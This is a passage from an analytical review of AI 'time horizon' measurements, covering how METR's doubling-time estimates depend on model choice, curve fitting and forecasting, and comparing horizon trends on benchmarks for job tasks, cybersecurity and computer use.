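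Much of this spread could come from the choice of first model. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of 9.2 minutes, and o1, released that December, has a horizon of 39 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon doubled every 98 days. But the GPT-4 of November 2023 already had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, almost as long as GPT-4o's, and starting from that model gives a doubling time of 180 days.

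### Which models count

Counting only record-setters keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line, but it also favours overestimates, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured horizon is too long. If the overestimates are about equally large every year, they raise the whole line without changing the doubling time. But if the newest horizons are also the noisiest, as they were in early 2026, the line becomes a little too steep.

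The effect was small in 2025. METR's January announcement lists TH1 horizons for ten models released between February and November 2025, seven of which set a record. A line through the seven gives a doubling time of 147 days, compared with 150 for all ten. Epoch AI found an acceleration with each of four ways of choosing models. One used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in the days between records so that a rush of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

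METR's limited staff time matters more. METR doesn't test every notable model, and it warns readers on its live page not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable ones. If METR had been too busy to test Opus 4.5, the line through 2025's remaining record-setters would have given a doubling time of 179 days instead of 147. Extending the window back to March 2023 by adding the two GPT-4 versions shrinks the difference to six days (184 without Opus 4.5, 178 with it).

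A gap in testing can also put the wrong models in the fit. If METR doesn't test a model that would have set a record, a weaker model released a month later may count as the new record, which lowers the recent end of the trend line.

Using release dates instead of training dates adds a smaller error. A fixed delay between training and release shifts the trend line sideways without changing the doubling time. But if developers held models back for six months in 2023 and only two months in 2025, the models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would span 36 months of training dates and only 32 months of release dates, and the measured doubling time would be 11% too short. Kwa and colleagues tried estimated training dates as a robustness check and found their results largely unchanged.

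### One uncertain model at the end

The missing Opus 4.5 had so much influence because the first and last points on a line do the most to tilt it. For n models spread evenly over W months, an error of one doubling in the last horizon changes the growth rate by

6(n − 1) / (W × n × (n + 1)) doublings per month

A longer window reduces this twice over, since W is larger and the window usually contains more models. Suppose that the true doubling time is four months, that a new record-setter appears every three months, and that every horizon is exact except the last:

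| Window | Models | Doubling time if the last horizon is twice too long | Doubling time if it is half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 3.16 months | 5.45 months |
| 3 years | 13 | 3.83 months | 4.18 months |
| 6 years | 25 | 3.95 months | 4.05 months |

An error of a factor of two is common in a single horizon estimate. It can make steady growth look like it is speeding up or slowing down in the one-year window, but it barely affects the trend fitted over the six-year window.

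This matters for models above TH1.1's 16-hour limit, such as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. An analyst could leave Mythos out, enter it at 16 hours as a cautious minimum, or use a longer estimate. The next table shows the results of adding Mythos to the seven models used in earlier sections. The only other models in the short window are o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Treatment of Mythos | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since April 2025 |
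|---|---|---|
| Left out | 132 days | 122 days |
| 16 hours | 129 days | 118 days |
| 32 hours | 123 days | 96 days |
| 64 hours | 118 days | 81 days |

Leaving out every model above the limit also biases the fit, making growth look slower than it is. Of several models with true horizons near 16 hours, only those whose measured horizons happened to fall below the limit would stay in the fit. A better method would enter each model above the limit as "at least 16 hours", just as survival analysis treats the time of a baseliner who gave up as a minimum.

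### Straight line or bend

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a linear trend, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity on a fixed date. Both fitted badly. A straight line in minutes from GPT-2 to o3 would give GPT-3 a horizon of over 20 minutes, but GPT-3 failed every HCAST task. The exponential trend had an R² of at least 0.96. Kwa and colleagues argue that with only 12 models, a curve with more parameters would probably fit noise.

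That is good evidence against a linear trend, but it does little to rule out acceleration, even strong acceleration. If the doubling rate rose steadily and tripled over the period, a straight line fitted to the log of the time horizon at evenly spaced, noise-free points would still have an R² of 0.98.

Moss made the comparison directly on the TH1.1 data, using the item-response model described earlier and four possible paths for ability over time. The straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic path accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating path levels off. All four predicted the models' results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The average date for a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss connects with the AI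 Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. The saturating path almost never reached one month.

The power law's estimates gave no support to growth slower than exponential. Fitting a fifth path, with a singularity at a finite date, was uninformative because the data did not shift the estimated date from Moss's starting assumptions.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four paths to the merged data. The four still fitted about equally well, but a single smooth path did not fit well around mid-2024, where the data has a visible kink.

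*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, supports the flattening path. It fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. A standard logistic S-curve fitted to horizons in hours levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so after that point the horizon can never double again. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the next model released landing far above the predicted curve.

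One failed S-curve doesn't rule out the others. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so, as METR points out, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This resemblance is also why Moss's saturating path fitted well. Growth may well level off one day, but METR's data contain no useful information about when.

People who expect acceleration also rely mostly on arguments from outside the chart. Jacob Hilton argued on LessWrong against giving much weight, such as more than 5%, to an accelerating fit to METR's measurements. One of the forecasters who had used such a fit mostly agreed that the past data show little, but said the reasons for it were conceptual.

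The main conceptual reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth would never reach that, so growth must at some point be faster if anyone builds such an AI. Cotra describes how this could start. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split between people, but a project of many months usually consists of pieces that take a few weeks each. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size, with some handing out work to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

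Forecasts depend heavily on this question. In its January note on limitations, METR says the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to exactly how fast growth accelerates, and that there is little data on that rate.

### Dating the speed-up

It is easier to show that the trend has already changed than to predict a future change. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of a past change. o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and thought the faster trend might be noise.

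Epoch used a stricter test a year later. It fitted each candidate curve to the models released up to some date, beginning with January 2024, and scored the curve's predictions for the next six months. Then it moved the date forward and repeated the test. Because the score depends only on later models, extra parameters don't improve it just by fitting the earlier ones more closely. The best predictions came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the break in the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

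Epoch found both a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived and faster growth afterwards, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, except for a single extra doubling halfway through a three-year window. A straight line fitted to that window gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. A forecaster who extended the line would be treating a one-off gain as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

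The speed-up in horizons must also be present in ability, because METR's published horizons follow Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates almost exactly. Without that match, the time scale might seem to explain part of the speed-up, since the frontier horizon rose from nine minutes to 29 between May and October 2024, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length in that range.

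Kwa and colleagues suggested that the most likely cause of the faster growth was training, because developers had begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to carry out long sequences of actions. Developers might keep finding such gains, or they might have used up the easy ones, in which case growth would slow again. Epoch adds that within the same few months, models also began writing out their reasoning and using more computing power to answer. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

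There may since have been a second acceleration, with a different cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

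Public time horizons don't clearly show this doubling of pace. They rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later. That is 2.9 doublings, or about one every four months, which is close to the rate since 2023. However, the earlier figure uses TH1.1 and the later one uses TH2, and METR's assessment covers one company and uses a different index of capability.

### Forecasts made from the line

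In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They also showed that the date depends more on the doubling time, and so on the choice of trend, than on the starting horizon. With o1's 39-minute horizon as the starting point, a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month horizon by 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would delay it by 0.6 years.

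The trend with the shorter doubling time has been more accurate so far. Extending o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to November 2026 gives about 13 hours with a doubling time of 207 days, and about 31 hours with the 143 days measured on 2024 models. METR's newest measurements were about a working week.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

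In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Cotra started from the pace since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case recent growth was faster. By March, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours, partly because Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

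Both numbers are close to what METR's own doubling times give when extended from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 22 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 45 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 122 hours |

In November, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, which is closest to the middle row. Cotra's January forecast gave too much weight to years before the break, and the March guess now looks too high, at least for the public models METR has measured.

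## Time horizons measured on other kinds of work

All of these forecasts extend a trend in software and research tasks. In the 2025 study that introduced the assumed slope of 0.6, METR checked whether horizons on other kinds of work grow in a similar way. It collected scores from nine existing benchmarks for which it could also estimate how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments. The benchmarks range from science questions and maths contests to video, driving and operating a computer through its screen.

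### From a single score to a horizon

For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual questions or for groups of easy, medium and hard questions, so it could fit a slope for each model. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it used the slope of 0.6 from its own suite and found the horizon at which the formula predicts that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from its ordinary method, and usually within 25%.

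METR took the human times from whatever sources it could find. Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems from MATH, a collection of school contest problems, and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed eight, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes with time estimates from two experts. For OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use, METR used the lengths of human demonstrations.

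METR also lengthened the human times where it knew how often people fail. The adjusted time is the total that randomly chosen people would spend if they tried the task one after another until one succeeded. People complete about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided every OSWorld time by 0.72. Scaling all the times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

### What METR found

On science questions, contest maths, competitive programming and METR's own suite, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which tests website use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

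METR reasonably concluded that its own doubling time was not an outlier, but the range of doubling times is wide. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold.

One of the fastest trends also depends heavily on the adjustment for human failures. On Mock AIME, a set of questions from an American school maths contest, the horizon doubled about every three months. METR assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant solves the easiest question 98% of the time and the hardest 10% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the adjustment makes the hardest question ten times as long and hardly changes the easiest. The longest question is then 49 times as long as the shortest instead of five times, a range of 5.6 doublings instead of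 2.3. Without the adjustment, the doubling time would be about seven months. METR did not make this adjustment for its own suite.

### Whether the method favours agreement

The borrowed slope makes the estimated doubling times more similar. The doubling time is b/r, and an overall score is mostly informative about r. If scores on two benchmarks improve equally fast in log-odds, using a slope of 0.6 for both gives nearly the same doubling time, even if human time predicts difficulty well on one and poorly on the other.

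On LiveCodeBench, assuming the slope of METR's own suite, 0.6, would make the doubling time look less than half as long as it is. METR calculated that the two slopes would match only if hard LiveCodeBench problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones. Kwa estimates that they take only five times as long. That is 2.3 doublings rather than 5.3, so LiveCodeBench's fitted slope must be around 1.4.

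In METR's comparisons on AIME and GPQA, growth again looked faster with the shortcut than with fuller data. METR attributes the difference on AIME to missing data for early 2024 models and the difference on GPQA to lower slopes for the strongest models. The trends for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench, a robotics benchmark, will depend on the borrowed slope until someone gets task-level results for them, which METR lists as a future experiment.

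The shortcut also makes the measured horizon depend on the length of a benchmark's tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a model that scores between 10% and 90% on two-minute tasks is assigned a horizon between about ten seconds and 25 minutes. OSWorld's median task takes people roughly two minutes, so METR could hardly have measured a horizon of several hours on it. The gap between computer use and software was nevertheless real in early 2025, since agents failed many two-minute desktop tasks while completing half of software tasks that took people over an hour.

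METR's rule of excluding benchmarks on which most slopes are below 0.25 has a narrower effect. If models improve as fast as they do on METR's suite, where r is about 0.14 a month, a slope of 0.25 gives a doubling time of 1.8 months. So the rule tends to remove benchmarks that would show a doubling time under two months, the bottom of METR's reported range. It doesn't remove benchmarks with long doubling times, such as Tesla's, at 20 months.

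A bigger source of bias is which benchmarks exist. METR points out that people may build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to get better at. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Video length and freelance prices

Video understanding did not meet METR's rule. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour, a slope of roughly 0.14 per doubling of video length. Extending the curve puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the benchmark. Because the slope is so low, raising the score on the longest videos from 67% to 70% would double the horizon.

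A person can skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long a question about it takes to answer. METR therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions are labelled with the length of the relevant clips. Clip length also had little or no effect on success. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs about as many steps as a question about a short one.

Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, where the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to a job's price range. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble its own coding tasks and those in SWE-bench Verified, and human time predicts success on both. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and suggests reporting the share of the available money that a model earns.

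### Job tasks rated by workers

The largest study outside software, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found that across most text-based work, the time a task takes a person only weakly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. The study started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

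People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The data include more than 60,000 ratings on tasks lasting from under a minute to over a week.

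Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, which is a third of METR's cut-off. Mertens and colleagues compare this to a rising tide, with models getting a little better at tasks of every length. If the curve were steep, progress would be more like a crashing wave, and models would quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to passing nearly all of them.

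Yet the doubling times are among the shortest reported. The length of task that frontier models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months if success means a score of at least 7, every 2.4 months if it means at least 8, and every 1.6 months if it means a 9.

These doubling times are short because the slope is shallow. The doubling time is b/r, the slope divided by the rate at which the log-odds rise. In the fit for frontier models, the slope is 0.093 per doubling and the log-odds of a score of at least 7 rise by 0.41 a year, or 0.034 a month, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. On METR's suite the log-odds rise four times as fast, by about 0.14 a month, but the doubling time is longer, at 4.3 months, because the slope is more than six times as steep.

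The next table keeps the monthly improvement at 0.034 and changes only the slope:

| Slope per doubling | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year | Success on a task that started at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.5 months | 1.6-fold | 69% |
| 0.3 | 8.8 months | 2.6-fold | 69% |
| 0.093 (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.7 months | 22-fold | 69% |
| 0.02 | 18 days | 1.5-million-fold | 69% |

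The models in every row improve by the same amount at every task, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models went from giving usable answers on about 60% of tasks that take people 1.5 hours to just over 70%. Measured as a horizon, the same improvement raised the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours.

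Where progress appears fastest can depend on which of the two measures is used. The doubling time is shortest for work of superior quality, at 1.6 months. But the failure rate at that standard takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient work. The measures differ partly because the curve for superior work is even flatter.

### Why the curve might be so flat

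Mertens and colleagues considered whether their curve is flat only because O\*NET has no tasks that take a few seconds. They refitted METR's original data without the shortest tasks, and the slope fell only from 0.33 to 0.30 per doubling. (Both are below METR's usual 0.6, probably because one curve covered weak and strong models together.) They think a more likely reason for the flat curve is that METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, are more deterministic, while ordinary work mixes many skills and has many acceptable answers.

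Occupation doesn't seem to be the main cause. For computer and mathematical jobs, the slope was 0.09 per doubling, almost as flat as the average. In about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare support, the slope was indistinguishable from zero, so a doubling time for those jobs would be meaningless.

Errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that these errors would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the whole difference from METR's data. Smaller errors would still shorten the measured doubling time, because they lower b without lowering r. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the true slope is nearly twice as steep as the measured one, and the doubling time is about five months instead of 2.7. Inconsistent quality ratings distort the doubling time less, because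 they shrink b and r by similar proportions.

The task format is another source of doubt, because a week's work rarely fits into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer. If raters reported the time for the full job but judged only the short written part, long tasks would look easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could also have lowered the models' scores on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. The study doesn't cover work that involves opening files, using software or dealing with other people over several rounds.

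### Cybersecurity

Several groups have measured time horizons in cybersecurity, using designs closer to METR's. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own suite of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

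In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Leaving out any one model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the change. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for a similar period.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The suite's six longest tasks take eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 passed five, so the suite, like TH1.1, can't be used to measure how far the models' horizons extend beyond those tasks.

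AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. Newer models benefit most from a higher limit, so the current one probably lowers their horizons more than those of older models and makes the measured doubling time too long.

Sean Peters made an earlier estimate in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applying METR's method to five existing benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The horizon doubled about every five months over the previous five years, reaching six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed the estimate's main weaknesses, including that it used only one attempt per task and relied on estimated human times.

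Peters later helped found Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the measurement with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

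The doubling times of five months from 2025 and 5.7 months from Lyptus are close, but they cover different periods. Over the longer period, Lyptus's doubling time is almost twice the 2025 figure. The horizons themselves also differ. Working back from three hours in February 2026 at 5.7 months per doubling gives a horizon of about 68 minutes in June 2025, 11 times the six minutes Peters measured. Different tasks and human times can evidently change a cyber horizon by a factor of ten.

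More recent tests give no doubling time. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. That is a large jump between models, but AISI has too few ranges to fit a success curve.

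### Computer use by length of task

Agents can now complete most of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version called OSWorld-Verified. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) therefore introduces 108 much longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and a bank account. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. A workflow counts as complete only if the agent meets all of its checkpoints, which average 27 per workflow.

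Two annotators estimated the human time for each workflow by choosing a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The share of workflows that agents completed falls with length:

| Human time | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 45–90 minutes | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90–137 minutes | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137–163 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
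| 163–360 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these agents reaches 50% in any band, so their horizons lie below most of the data. A logistic curve fitted to GPT-5.5's results has a slope of about 0.5 to 0.6 and crosses 50% at five to eight minutes. The slope estimate is based on only 15 completed workflows, so the true value could easily be half or one and a half times as large.

Opus 4.8's scores on both versions give a second estimate of the slope. It completed 20.6% of the new workflows. Between the two versions, its log-odds of success fall by 2.97 while the median task length doubles 5.6 times, which gives a slope of 0.53 and a horizon of about 17 minutes. This estimate is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in more than length, but it suggests that METR's borrowed slope of 0.6 was a reasonable guess for computer use.

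It also allows a rough check on the growth rate. METR's results put the computer-use horizon at one to two and a half minutes in March 2025. Growth from there to 17 minutes by June 2026 implies a doubling time of about four to five and a half months, close to METR's trend for software. But Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, about 40 times as long as the 17-minute computer-use horizon.

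The reasons for failure seem to have changed. When METR did its study, the OSWorld paper had attributed more than 75% of a sample of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and METR suspected that poor tools were to blame. On the new benchmark, agents mostly handle the interface well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive while they work, and don't check their results. Strict scoring also keeps completion rates low, because an agent must meet every checkpoint in a workflow. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about a quarter of the workflows. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%.

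### Agreement and shared assumptions

The table below collects the results, with METR's suite for comparison. Slopes are per doubling of human time, and horizons are at 50% success unless the table gives another rate.

| Kind of work | Source of human time | Slope | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, TH1.1 | Timed baseliners; 29% estimated | About 0.6 | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months |
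| Science questions (GPQA) | Two experts' estimates | Fitted; weaker for the best models | 50–200+ minutes (2025) | 2–6 months |
| Contest maths (Mock AIME) | Assumed division of exam time | Fitted | 50–200+ minutes (2025) | About 3 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | One researcher's rule of thumb | About 1.4 | 50–200+ minutes (2025) | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Demonstrations and recordings | 0.6, borrowed | About 2 minutes (2025) | Similar to software |
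| Tesla driving | Distance and assumed speed | Not needed | – | About 20 months |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Length of the video | About 0.14 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Freelance software (SWE-Lancer) | None; price instead | No significant relation | – | – |
| Job tasks, score of 7 or more | Raters' estimates | 0.08 | 1.5 hours at 60% (2024) | 2.7 months |
| Job tasks, score of 8 or more | Raters' estimates | 0.08 | – | 2.4 months |
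| Job tasks, score of 9 | Raters' estimates | 0.06 | – | 1.6 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Over a third timed; rest estimated | – | 16 minutes at 80% (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Peters | Estimates | – | 6 minutes (2025) | About 5 months |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus | Study with ten experts | – | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | Two annotators' ranges | 0.5–0.6 | 5–8 minutes (GPT-5.5), extrapolated | One date only |

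AISI's result is the best independent confirmation of METR's recent doubling time. Using its own tasks, experts and agent software, AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 from METR's data. But the confirmation is fairly narrow. METR's suite already contains cybersecurity tasks, both suites consist of self-contained problems with a clear test of success, and both have been used to measure largely the same models. If training on checkable problems speeds up progress on one suite, it should on the other too.

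The Lyptus study adds new human data, but its method is less independent. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters describes the study as an extension of METR's methodology, and he also produced the earlier five-month estimate. The study and that estimate are therefore weaker evidence together than two unrelated studies would be.

METR's cross-domain results are useful mainly because they cover so many skills. Scores rose quickly on all the main benchmarks. METR converted those scores into doubling times of two to six months using rough estimates of how long the tasks take humans and, on several benchmarks, a slope measured elsewhere. The rise in scores doesn't depend on that slope.

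Mertens and colleagues describe their doubling time of 2.7 months as broadly consistent with METR's faster estimates. The match is weak support for METR's trend, because the doubling time depends on the ratio between how fast success rates improve and how steeply they fall as tasks get longer, and both rates are much lower on job tasks than in METR's data. Inconsistent ratings may also hide part of the improvement on job tasks.

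Tesla's driving data avoid most of these problems. METR took the average distance between times a driver had to take over, converted it into driving time, and multiplied by 0.69 to get the length of drive that half of drivers would complete without taking over. This assumes a constant failure rate, as Ord's half-life does, but doesn't require a success curve or an estimate of difficulty. The data also come from ordinary use rather than a benchmark. They show by far the slowest growth in the table, but they cover only one company, and METR thinks its competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. Drivers may also turn the system on only where they expect it to work well.
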